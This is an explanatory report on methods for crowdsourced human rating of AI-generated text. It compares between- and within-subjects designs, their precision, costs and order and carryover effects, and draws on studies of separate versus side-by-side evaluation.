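# Designing crowdsourced human evaluations of AI-generated text: between- and within-subjects designs and order effects

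## How a crowdsourced rating study is put together

In a crowdsourced human evaluation, researchers pay people over the internet to read AI-generated text and rate its quality. Usually the researchers are comparing two or more versions of a chatbot, translation program or summariser, and they take the version with the highest average rating to be the best. The raters, whom researchers call workers, are members of the public. They are recruited through a company that keeps a large pool of workers, shows them the available jobs and passes on their pay.

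Average ratings depend on the raters and how the texts are presented, as well as on the texts themselves. Some people rate generously whatever they read. A middling answer can look poor right after an excellent one, and showing two answers on the same screen encourages raters to compare them. How much these effects change the result depends on the study's design, which sets which worker rates which texts, in what order, on what kind of screen and with what scale.

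### Mechanical Turk and its successors

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the first platform researchers used widely to recruit participants, according to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, a study of six such platforms. Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs that paid a few cents each, The Next Web reported in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*.

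On Amazon Mechanical Turk, whoever posted the work, called the requester, split a project into small self-contained tasks called human intelligence tasks, or HITs. The requester gave each HIT a title, a description, a reward and a time limit, and set the qualifications workers needed and how many different workers could do it. Workers browsed the list, often previewed a task, and accepted the ones they wanted. Accepting a HIT created an assignment, one worker's own copy of the HIT, which the worker had to submit before the time ran out. The requester then approved or rejected the submission. Approval released the reward, and was automatic if the requester didn't act within a set delay. Amazon advised requesters to keep that delay short in *Approving and rejecting work*. Amazon also charged a fee of 20% on top of the reward, and a further 20% when ten or more workers did the same HIT, according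 to its *Pricing*.

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026). The closure notice gives no reason beyond an unspecified "assessment". Many researchers had left by then, but not all, and it is hard to say how many. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had crowdsourced written answers, 53% had used a rival platform called Prolific and 47% had used Mechanical Turk, but these figures don't show how many had switched. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a move to Prolific and attributes it to worries about data quality. A small test in the same paper gives some support to those worries. Checks on a five-minute survey run on both platforms flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants for answering with the help of a language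 model, against 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Gordon (2026), in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era*, also describes researchers leaving a declining platform, but wrote the piece for Prolific, which stood to gain. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* found that Mechanical Turk was still widely used in psychology papers published in 2024.

A study planned now would probably run on Prolific or another alternative to Mechanical Turk, such as CloudResearch. The steps are much the same as on Mechanical Turk. The researcher posts a study, people choose to take part, and they receive money for a completed submission. Prolific sets a minimum of £6 or $8 an hour and recommends at least £9 or $12 (*What is your pricing?*), whereas Mechanical Turk let requesters pay almost nothing. Prolific adds a fee of one third of the rewards for universities and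 non-profits, and about 43% for companies. Platforms also let researchers restrict who may take part, such as by country or past record. Published studies still use the word HIT, most often for a single page or bundle of rating work.

### Why people still do the rating

Software can score text far more cheaply than people can, but its scores can be wrong, and checking them takes human ratings. Older automatic scores count the words that a text shares with a reference written by a person. *How to do human evaluation* (Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the reference is "The boy walked his dog yesterday". The sentences "the boy walked his pet yesterday" and "the boy ate his dog yesterday" get identical scores on one version of BLEU, a standard measure of this kind. A language model acting as judge is unlikely to make that mistake, but readers are still needed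 to test whether its ratings match what they think. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 human labelling tasks in papers on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, and used a language model to extract the details from each paper. The model agreed with a reference set about as well as human labellers agreed with one another (0.61 against 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but people had to label 41 papers by hand to establish this. The case for asking people is stronger still for a quality such as helpfulness, because the study is trying to measure whether people find an answer helpful.

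### Systems, prompts, outputs and ratings

Suppose a team has a chat assistant, variant A, and wants to know whether any of three modified variants, B, C and D, improves on it. A is the baseline, and each of the four variants is a *system*, meaning a text generator under comparison. The team collects 80 *prompts*, or inputs, such as "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Each system answers every prompt once, and each answer is an *output*, so there are 4 × 80 = 320 outputs to rate.

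The team must also define "better". A *criterion* is the quality that workers judge, here helpfulness, and a *rating* is the score that one worker gives one output on that criterion, here a whole number from 1 to 7. Criteria vary widely between studies. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences and found that fluency was the most frequent criterion, with 13 uses, while 25 others appeared only once each. Some of these probably overlap under different names, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

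The variant is the independent variable, which the team changes, and the rating is the dependent variable, which it measures. Schuff and colleagues advise care about exactly what changes between systems. If C had both a new architecture and new training data, a higher rating for C could be due to either change or both, and no analysis of the ratings could separate their effects.

Suppose, for illustration, that five workers rate each output, which makes 1,600 ratings. If a rating takes 45 seconds, a worker can do 20 in 15 minutes and earns $3 at the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends. The study then needs 80 workers, who receive $240 in total. With the fee of one third, a university pays $320 before any tax.

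### Which systems each worker rates

The team could divide those 1,600 ratings among the workers, who are the "subjects", in different ways. In a *between-subjects* design, each worker rates outputs of only one system, so the systems are compared using different people's ratings. In a *within-subjects* design, each worker rates outputs of every system in the comparison, so the systems can be compared within one person's ratings. The grid shows how many outputs of each variant a few of the 80 workers would rate.

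| Design | Worker | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subjects | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Within-subjects | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With 80 workers, both designs yield 400 ratings of each variant and cost the same. In the first design, A's average comes from 20 people who have seen only A, and B's comes from 20 other people. In the second, all four averages come from the same 80 people, each of whom has rated A, B, C and D. There are also intermediate designs, such as having every worker rate A and one of the other three variants.

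Studies also differ in whether a worker sees the same prompt once or several times. In the between-subjects design, a worker sees each prompt once, because a single variant has only one output for the prompt about red wine. The within-subjects design allows either arrangement, and the grid looks the same for both. A worker could see 20 different prompts, with each of the four variants answering five, or just five prompts, each shown four times with a different variant's answer. Either way, the worker rates five outputs per variant. When prompts repeat, an easy or dull one affects all four variants alike, but by the fourth answer about wine stains the worker has already read three others. With 20 different prompts, the worker comes to each one fresh, but the five for A may happen to be easier than the five for B, so the team has to rotate prompts across workers to give every variant's answer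 to every prompt its share of ratings.

Older studies often avoided these questions by having every rater rate every output. Van der Lee and colleagues found a median of four raters and 100 items per evaluation, and in 83% of the papers that gave the figures, all raters saw all items. Four colleagues or students may agree to that, but at 45 seconds per output, the 320 outputs in the example would take each person four hours, and crowd workers expect to spend only a few minutes on a task. A crowdsourced study therefore needs a plan for which workers rate which outputs, and the marketplace does not supply one. If the team had posted each output on Mechanical Turk as a separate HIT, workers would have rated as many as they liked. One might have rated only three outputs, all from variant C, while another rated a hundred from all four variants. To get either of the designs in the grid, the team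 has to bundle the outputs in advance or send each worker to a web page that assigns them.

### One at a time or side by side

Researchers choose which systems each worker rates and, separately, how the screen presents the outputs. People often confuse these two choices. In *separate rating*, the screen shows a prompt and one output, and the worker gives the output a number before seeing the next one. In *side-by-side rating*, the screen shows two or more outputs for the same prompt, and the worker rates each of them or picks the best. Rating scales and preference questions, which ask the rater to choose between outputs, are both common. In the 2018 papers, van der Lee and colleagues counted 14 uses of a five-point rating scale and 10 of preference questions.

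The confusion arises because the two choices constrain each other in one direction. A side-by-side screen puts at least two systems in front of the worker, so it rules out a between-subjects design, and it always repeats the prompt. The converse does not hold. A worker in a within-subjects study may read the four answers about red wine on four successive screens, or with answers to other prompts in between, and never have two in view at once. The example allows three main combinations:

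- each worker rates one variant, one output at a time;
- each worker rates all four variants, one output at a time, and the prompts may or may not repeat;
- each worker rates all four variants side by side, prompt by prompt.

When a paper describes its study only as "within-subjects," readers can't tell whether workers compared answers directly or from memory. Only 12.5% of the 2018 papers reported this kind of detail, such as the order of the items, how the researchers varied that order, or whether raters judged several criteria at the same time.

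### What the designer has to decide

For the four variants of the chat assistant, the team has these decisions to take before it pays anyone:

- whether each worker rates one variant, all four, or some of them;
- whether a worker who rates several variants sees their answers to the same prompt or to different ones, and whether those answers share a screen;
- in what order the outputs come, and how that order changes from worker to worker;
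- whether one question about helpfulness is enough, and what the numbers from 1 to 7 should mean to the person choosing among them;
- which comparisons count. Setting B, C and D each against the baseline takes three comparisons, while setting every variant against every other takes six;
- how many workers to recruit and how many ratings to collect per output, given the smallest difference in helpfulness that the team would act on;
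- whom to admit, whose ratings to throw out, and how to analyse the rest, with the rules fixed before the first rating arrives.

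## Rating one system or several: what each design gains and risks

The four-variant study costs a university $320 whether each worker rates one variant (between-subjects) or all four (within-subjects). The within-subjects design can measure the difference between two variants about three times as precisely, because it compares ratings from the same people. But seeing one variant can change how a worker rates another.

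### Where the extra precision comes from

A worker's rating of an output from variant A or B is the sum of four parts: the variant's average rating, the worker's leniency, the worker's particular taste for that variant, and noise. Leniency raises or lowers a worker's ratings of both variants by the same amount. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which examines language models as essay markers, counts leniency among the classic, extensively documented effects in human marking. Taste differs between variants, and one worker may enjoy B's chatty tone while another finds it tiresome. Noise covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or an unusually good answer.

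Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much each part varies. Let La be the variance of leniency, Lp the variance of workers' tastes for particular systems, and Le the variance of the noise. Suppose n workers rate each system, giving it m ratings each. Averaging a worker's m ratings divides the noise variance by m but doesn't reduce the variance from leniency or taste, because the same person brings both to every rating. One worker's average for a system therefore has variance La + Lp + Le/m, and the average over n workers has variance (La + Lp + Le/m)/n.

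In a between-subjects design, different people produce the averages for A and B, so the two variances add up. In a within-subjects design, a worker who adds half a point to everything adds it to A and B alike, and subtracting one average from the other removes it. La drops out. The variance of the estimated difference between A and B is then:

- between subjects: 2(La + Lp + Le/m)/n
- within subjects: 2(Lp + Le/m)/n

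Suppose, for illustration, that La = 0.5, Lp = 0.1, Le = 0.8 and m = 10 on a seven-point scale. The team wants a standard error of 0.1, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 points either side of the estimate. The variance is the square of the standard error, so it must fall to 0.01.

In the between-subjects design, the variance is 2(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.08)/n, or 1.36/n, so the team needs 136 workers per system, or 272 workers giving 2,720 ratings in total. In the within-subjects design, the variance is 2(0.1 + 0.08)/n, or 0.36/n, so the team needs only 36 workers. Each rates ten outputs from A and ten from B, for a total of 720 ratings. At 15 cents a rating plus the one-third fee, the between-subjects study costs $544 and the within-subjects study costs $144.

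With the same values and the original plan's 80 workers and 1,600 ratings, the standard error of a difference between variants is 0.25 if each variant has its own 20 workers, who give 20 ratings each. It is 0.08 if all 80 workers rate five outputs from every variant. A real difference of 0.3 points would usually go undetected in the between-subjects study but would be clear in the within-subjects study.

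The more systems a study compares, the fewer participants a within-subjects design needs relative to a between-subjects one. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) notes that with k conditions, a within-subjects design often needs fewer than 1/k as many participants. With the illustrative values, comparing four variants at the target precision would take 544 workers between subjects or 36 within subjects, though each of the 36 would have to rate 40 outputs.

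The team also has to analyse the ratings as paired. Differences between people widen an ordinary confidence interval but typically play no part in a within-subjects comparison, so Loftus and Masson (1994) proposed a special interval for these designs in *Using Confidence Intervals in Within-Subject Designs*. If the team treated the 36 workers' ratings of A and B as coming from separate groups, it would calculate a standard error of 0.19 instead of 0.10.

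### When the advantage shrinks

The ratio of 2,720 ratings to 720 depends on the values chosen. The table changes one value at a time and keeps the target standard error at 0.1.

| Values | Between subjects | Within subjects | Ratio of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 272 workers, 2,720 ratings | 36 workers, 720 ratings | 3.8 |
| Workers differ little in leniency (La = 0.1) | 112 workers, 1,120 ratings | 36 workers, 720 ratings | 1.6 |
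| Workers disagree about which system is better (Lp = 0.5) | 432 workers, 4,320 ratings | 116 workers, 2,320 ratings | 1.9 |
| One rating per worker per system (m = 1) | 560 workers, 560 ratings | 180 workers, 360 ratings | 1.6 |

The last row is the most useful for planning. A between-subjects study with one rating per worker needs 560 ratings, about a fifth of the 2,720 it needs with ten. Further ratings from the same worker add little because they share that worker's leniency. A team that has to run a between-subjects study should therefore recruit many workers and ask each for only a few ratings, as far as the fixed cost per worker allows. The team has to pay every new worker for the time spent reading the instructions.

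The illustrative values may also overstate the advantage of the within-subjects design. The proportion of ratings it saves equals the correlation between each worker's average ratings for A and B. That correlation is 0.74 in the main example and 0.36 with one rating per system. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculated a closely related figure for 30 outcomes from published social-science experiments and found a median of 0.27 and a range from about zero to 0.93. At 0.27, a within-subjects design would save about a quarter of the ratings.

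A pilot study can replace the illustrative values with real ones, but only if its workers each rate more than one system. When each worker sees a single system, the ratings contain only the sum of La and Lp, so no analysis can separate them. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), every evaluator rated every model on every question, so the researchers could estimate how much of the variation came from models, questions and evaluators.

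Both formulas leave out the prompts, on the assumption that prompt difficulty cancels. It does if A and B answer the same prompts and each prompt counts equally in the two averages. If each worker sees A and B answer different prompts, rotating the prompts makes difficulty cancel only over the whole study, and differences in difficulty still add noise to each worker's comparison. Even when difficulty cancels, B may be better than A at recipes and worse at arithmetic. The estimate then holds for the team's 80 prompts, and a different 80 might give a different result.

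The formulas also assume that workers finish. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* makes this point about survey experiments, where the expected gain in precision depends on the design not reducing the sample. In the example, between-subjects workers finish in 7.5 minutes. Within-subjects workers need 15 minutes for two variants and 30 for four, and some will give up.

### Practice, guessing and carryover

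Greenwald wrote partly in reply to the psychologist E. C. Poulton, who had warned that exposure to other conditions often changes how a condition affects participants, and that researchers should ordinarily avoid within-subjects designs. Greenwald agreed that this happens but thought the warning was too general. He divided the possible harm into three kinds: practice, sensitization and carryover.

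*Practice* means that people change as they repeat a task. Greenwald's example is a test of motor skill under three levels of noise. If everyone does the quiet condition on day one and the loudest on day three, improvement with practice hides the harm from the noise. Counterbalancing the order usually solves this, unless the conditions affect beginners and practised people differently. Workers who rate text also need a few outputs to settle into the scale. A worker who rates 20 outputs from one system gets as much practice as one who rates 20 from several, so practice is not a strong reason to avoid within-subjects designs. Between-subjects designs are still convenient because practice affects every system's ratings at the same positions in the sequence.

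*Sensitization* means that people notice what varies. In another of Greenwald's examples, a researcher changes the lighting in a workroom and measures output. Workers who notice the changes may form a theory about the study and act on it, which researchers now usually call a demand effect. A crowdworker who sees some answers in bullet points and others in friendly prose could easily decide that the study is about friendliness, and give higher ratings to the answers the researchers seem to want. A crowdworker who sees only one variant has much less information for guessing the study's purpose.

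Greenwald suggested camouflaging the important feature, for example by varying irrelevant ones to draw attention away from it. For the chat assistant, the team could mix in answers from an unrelated system and present the variants in an unpredictable order. It should not show the variants' names. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, and a label such as "new version" would create an expectation.

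Some studies need participants to notice differences. Greenwald pointed out that researchers who test how well people distinguish levels of brightness deliberately put the levels close together. If the team wants to know whether readers can tell B from A at all, a within-subjects design gives readers the best chance of doing so.

*Carryover* means that the effect of one condition persists while researchers measure the next. The standard example is a drug still in the bloodstream. In text evaluation, it could be a rater's memory of a better answer. Counterbalancing removes carryover only in some cases.

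Suppose that each worker rates a block of outputs from variant A and a block from variant B, and that half the workers start with A. If tiredness lowers every rating in the second block by 0.2 points, the effect cancels because it lowers A and B equally. Contrast effects do not cancel. If B is truly better by 0.3 points, but A looks 0.2 points worse to workers who have just read B, and B looks 0.2 points better to workers who have just read A, then the measured difference is 0.3 in the first blocks and 0.7 in the second blocks, which average to 0.5.

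Liu and Zhang proved the general rule for two conditions in two periods. Carryover does not bias the combined estimate if it is equal on average in both orders. If it is unequal, the estimate is biased by half the difference, however many people take part. The first period remains a valid between-subjects comparison because participants have not yet seen the other condition.

A test for a gap is too weak to justify using all the data when it finds none. In the example with 36 workers, the standard error of the gap is 0.51, so a gap would have to be about a full point to be statistically significant. The test would almost always miss the gap of 0.4 that turned 0.3 into 0.5. Using only the opening blocks would leave 18 workers per variant and a standard error of 0.27. Liu and Zhang also showed that choosing the analysis based on the test result makes the confidence interval unreliable. In simulations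 modelled on one survey experiment, an interval meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 92% of the time with no gap, and as little as 43% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points on a three-point scale.

Their alternative is to report how large the gap would have to be to overturn the result. For an estimated difference of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, a gap of 0.21 points, or 0.7 times the estimate, would be enough to remove statistical significance. In eight papers that Liu and Zhang reanalysed, the estimated gaps averaged 0.35 times the effect. With a gap of that size, the result in the example would still be significant, but not by a wide margin.

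Greenwald's remedy for carryover was to put more time between conditions, but online studies can rarely offer more than a pause. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) had 156 Prolific workers judge replies written by people and by language models, with a transition page between blocks to reduce carryover. A page probably does little to erase workers' memory of the previous block.

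### Whether users ever meet more than one system

Greenwald also argues that a study's design should match the situation researchers want to learn about. Researchers comparing two therapies for phobias should give each patient only one, because patients don't normally receive several. But newspaper readers see trustworthy and untrustworthy sources on the same page, so a study of how a source's credibility affects persuasion may be more realistic if each person sees both.

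Chat assistants fall in between. If the team plans to replace A with B without announcement, most users will see only one variant at a time, and a difference that workers notice only after seeing both may not matter much to those users. People who switch between competing assistants, or who remember how the old version answered, are more like workers in a within-subjects study, though few users read four answers to the same question.

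Greenwald accepted that a cleaner test of a hypothesis can justify a less realistic design. A team that has to choose one variant to release may reasonably run the most sensitive comparison it can, then check separately whether users notice the difference.

### What survey experiments found

These arguments show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes experiments in economics and psychology in which the two designs gave the same result, and others in which they did not. It is more informative when researchers randomly assign people to different designs for the same experiment, and the best-known tests of this kind come from political science.

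*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies comparing the usual survey experiment with repeated designs. The usual design shows each person one version of a message or question and measures opinion once, afterwards. Repeated designs measure opinion twice, either before and after the message or once under each version. They tended to give the same results with much greater precision. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power, the usual design needed about 1,000 people and a repeated one needed between 200 and 600.

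Only one of the six studies used a within-subjects design in this report's sense. Its question was whether the government should spend more on "welfare" or, in the other version, on "assistance to the poor". Liu and Zhang reanalysed the answers of the 453 people who answered both versions. Support was 0.28 points lower for "welfare" on a three-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. Using only each person's first answer gave almost the same difference, 0.29, but a standard error of 0.070. With one answer per person, matching the precision of the paired answers would have taken more than four times as many people.

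A larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), was less reassuring about bias. It ran six experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 American adults in total. Three of the experiments compared question wordings within subjects. Across all 18 results, measuring opinion twice shrank effects by about 20% on average (95% confidence interval 12% to 29%). For the within-subjects experiments alone, the average shrinkage was 15% and not statistically significant, but it was 23% without one result from the Prolific sample. In that result, the effect of a drug clinic's distance from home on support for opening it was 77% larger in the repeated design.

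The gain in precision was large enough that Jordan and colleagues still recommended repeated measures for most purposes. In the nine within-subjects results, standard errors fell by 51% to 69% at equal sample size, and every effect was in the same direction in both designs. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reaches the same two conclusions.

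### How far this applies to rated text

The gain in precision should also hold for ratings of text, because it requires only that some workers rate more generously than others. There is less reason to expect the same 20% shrinkage, or even a bias in the same direction.

One plausible cause of the shrinkage is that people want to look consistent when they answer nearly the same question twice. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that measured opinion before and after a message, the shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. A worker who rates two different answers about red wine has little reason to give them the same number, and the contrast between them could exaggerate the difference in ratings. Within-subjects designs can produce larger effects in surveys too. *Evaluating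 methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports two experiments in which the evidence favoured this pattern, apparently because people took the chance to revise their opinion.

Survey respondents in these experiments also answered each question twice, whereas a worker may rate 20 or 40 outputs. Jordan and colleagues chose experiments with large known effects, but variants of one assistant may differ by only a few tenths of a point. A modest carryover gap could be that large. Their finding on spacing is probably more useful to a designer. Putting more survey questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage and may have increased it slightly. Adding filler to a rating task is therefore unlikely to make a within-subjects design safer.

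All of these survey comparisons treat the answers of people who saw only one version as correct, and measure bias as the distance from those answers. Greenwald doubted that this is generally justified, because seeing a single condition is itself a context that affects responses. The doubt is especially relevant to quality ratings, since workers who see only variant A must decide what deserves a 5 without knowing how good B, C and D are.

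## Why scores from separate groups of workers can mislead

A worker who rates an answer about red wine 5 out of 7 for helpfulness is judging it fairly good compared with something, but the instructions rarely specify what. The worker may be thinking of the other answers in the batch, the chatbot they use at home, or what a knowledgeable friend would have written. If two groups make different comparisons, they can give the same average score to answers of different quality.

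In a between-subjects study, the variant that a group reads can shape the standard by which the group rates it. Suppose all workers start with the same idea of an average answer, and their standard then moves 60% of the way towards the quality of what they read. If D is 0.5 points better than A, the standard in D's group ends up 0.3 points higher, so the ratings differ by only 0.2. Recruiting more workers makes the estimate more precise, but it still centres on 0.2 instead of 0.5. In a within-subjects study, workers rate both A and D by one standard, so the difference stays at 0.5.

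### Nine rated larger than 221

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Michael Birnbaum published in 1999. One group of people rated the size of the number 9 on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and a separate group rated 221. The average rating was higher for 9, although presumably nobody in either group thought 9 was the larger number. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 brings to mind other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

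Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment with 444 Mechanical Turk workers, who again rated 9 as larger than 221, at 6.10 against 4.51 on average. They also found that Birnbaum's explanation was probably wrong. More than half of the workers who judged 9 rated it exactly 9, apparently because they took the scale to mean the numbers from 1 to 10. Workers rated 221 as larger when they used a slider without numbers (3.79 against 2.61) or a scale from 1 to 1,000 (218 against 29). Birnbaum's result depends on asking people to rate numbers with numbers, which can't happen when they rate text.

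The general warning still holds, however. Using the slider, Leong and colleagues found that separate groups judged -2 to be larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58) and 9 to be larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94). Birnbaum's explanation probably applies here. The minus sign makes people think of negative numbers, and leading zeros make them think of hundreds. Leong and colleagues add that it isn't obvious in advance which materials will call up different standards, since 9 and 221 had seemed a plausible case.

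The same could happen with text. Workers who see only variant A's numbered steps may judge them as a manual, while workers who see only B's chatty replies may judge them as messages from a friend. The two averages would then measure how good A is for a manual and how good B is for a message.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Some qualities are also harder than others to judge without a comparison. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY, for between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*,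 give the average salaries that the students offered:

| Candidate | Students who saw both | Students who saw one |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot. Those who saw one candidate therefore relied mostly on the grade. Those who saw both could tell that one had seven times the experience, and they offered that candidate slightly more. The preference among students who saw both was weak (p = 0.1), but the reversal between judging candidates separately and judging them together was highly significant.

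In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. The students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc model ($256 against $212). Other students also learned that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Among them, those who saw only one player offered more for the 5-disc model, which had better sound ($222 against $177), as did students who saw both players.

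Hsee and colleagues tested this effect of range more directly. Each of 294 students saw one applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam and rated the applicant's potential from 0 to 10.

| What the students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
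| The worst is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

The gap between the lowest and highest scores was 0.7 points when students knew nothing about the range and 5.3 points when they knew it. A team that has to use separate groups can apply this by showing every worker the same poor answer and the same excellent answer before rating starts. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the exam study, because two examples define the range of helpfulness less exactly than two numbers define a range of scores.

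When people judge options separately, they can even value a clearly worse option more highly. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more than other people valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) describes a 403-person replication of three experiments from Hsee's paper. People judging separately again valued the lesser option more, with effects of 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations, but there was weaker support for the reversal when people saw both options.

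Workers can easily judge the tone, layout and spelling of a chat assistant's answer without seeing another answer, but completeness is hard to judge that way. Suppose assistants A and B each explain how to get a red wine stain out of a shirt. A's answer is neater, but only B's says to keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain is gone. A worker who sees only A's answer may not know that anything is missing. Hsee's results suggest that separate groups would give too much weight to A's neatness.

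### GPT-2's stories, rated apart and together

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) provides the clearest example in text evaluation. The study used 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with one story written by a person and another by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that often became incoherent within a paragraph. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In some experiments, workers saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories, while in another, each page showed both stories for the same prompt. No worker took part in more than one experiment. The researchers ran the human-only experiment three times, so the table gives a range for it.

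| Quality | Human, rated alone | GPT-2, rated alone | Human, side by side | GPT-2, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 |

When separate groups of workers rated GPT-2's stories and human-written ones, GPT-2 scored within 0.3 points of the human stories on coherence and relevance. It looked slightly worse or about as good, depending on which human-only run it was compared with. When the same workers rated both side by side, the gap grew to 0.44 points on coherence and 0.79 on relevance, mainly because GPT-2's scores fell. Its relevance score dropped by 0.74, while the human score stayed within the range of the earlier runs. Grammar scores stayed level, which is reasonable because GPT-2's grammar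 was generally fine.

Several things changed at once between these experiments. The side-by-side workers were different people, which matters because identical tasks in this study gave noticeably different averages on different days, and many workers barely read the stories. Pay rose from 20 to 35 cents a page, but each page now had two stories, so pay per story fell from 20 to 17.5 cents. Most importantly, only the side-by-side workers rated both human and GPT-2 stories. The result could come from seeing two stories together or from having read both kinds. The study had no group that rated a mixture of human and GPT-2 stories one at a time, which would have separated these explanations.

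Three English teachers rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 of GPT-2's, one at a time. On average, they gave the human stories 4.38 for coherence and 3.82 for relevance, and GPT-2's 3.73 and 2.54. The relevance gap was wider than when workers rated the stories side by side. Three more teachers, hired through Upwork, a freelance platform, showed the same pattern. Careful readers could therefore tell the two apart without seeing them together, as long as the same people read both. However, all the teachers read the human stories first, which may have made GPT-2's look worse. They also had far more practice than most workers, who rated only one or two stories. The first three teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale.

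Karpinska and colleagues recommend having workers rate human-written text alongside a model's output. Shared outputs can also show whether separate groups are using different standards. If the four-variant team ends every worker's batch with the same four outputs, all four groups should give them similar ratings. With 20 workers per variant and the earlier illustrative values for leniency and noise, the standard error of a gap between two groups would be about 0.26 points, so this check would detect only gaps of half a point or more.

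### The same readers in both conditions

Separating the effect of seeing translations alone or side by side from the effect of who rates them requires the same people to work both ways. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators mark the errors in each translation when it appeared alone and again when it appeared beside another system's version. The translators also picked the better of the two without marking errors. The researchers deliberately chose pairs of systems that were close in quality.

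The side-by-side screen made the translators much more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same mistake, translators marked it in both outputs 27% of the time when they read them separately and 67.5% of the time when they read them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. The systems' ranking was still stable in all three conditions. This makes sense if translators who read outputs separately miss errors more or less at random, since the misses then affect both systems about equally.

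A study with much newer models than GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. For *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) hired 15 avid readers to compare published human translations of 15 recent novels with translations made by a pipeline that used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each reader read about 8,000 words of one version and rated it before reading and rating the other, in an order that varied between readers. Even in these separate ratings, the human versions had about four times the odds of a higher score for smoothness and for acceptability as a published translation. Both differences were statistically significant.

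The readers then chose the version they would rather continue, and picked the human one in 19 of 30 cases (63%). After a day's break, they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%). Only the second result was statistically significant, but the percentages are close, so its significance appears to come mostly from the larger number of choices. The readers also already knew both texts by then, so we can't tell from this experiment how they would have compared the passages on first sight.

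Language models used as judges also benefit somewhat from side-by-side comparison. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), three recent models checked translations for errors, with the translations presented either one at a time or in pairs. The paired format improved how the models ranked translations on accuracy and fluency, but did not make them better overall at locating errors. These results come from models, and people may benefit from the format for other reasons.

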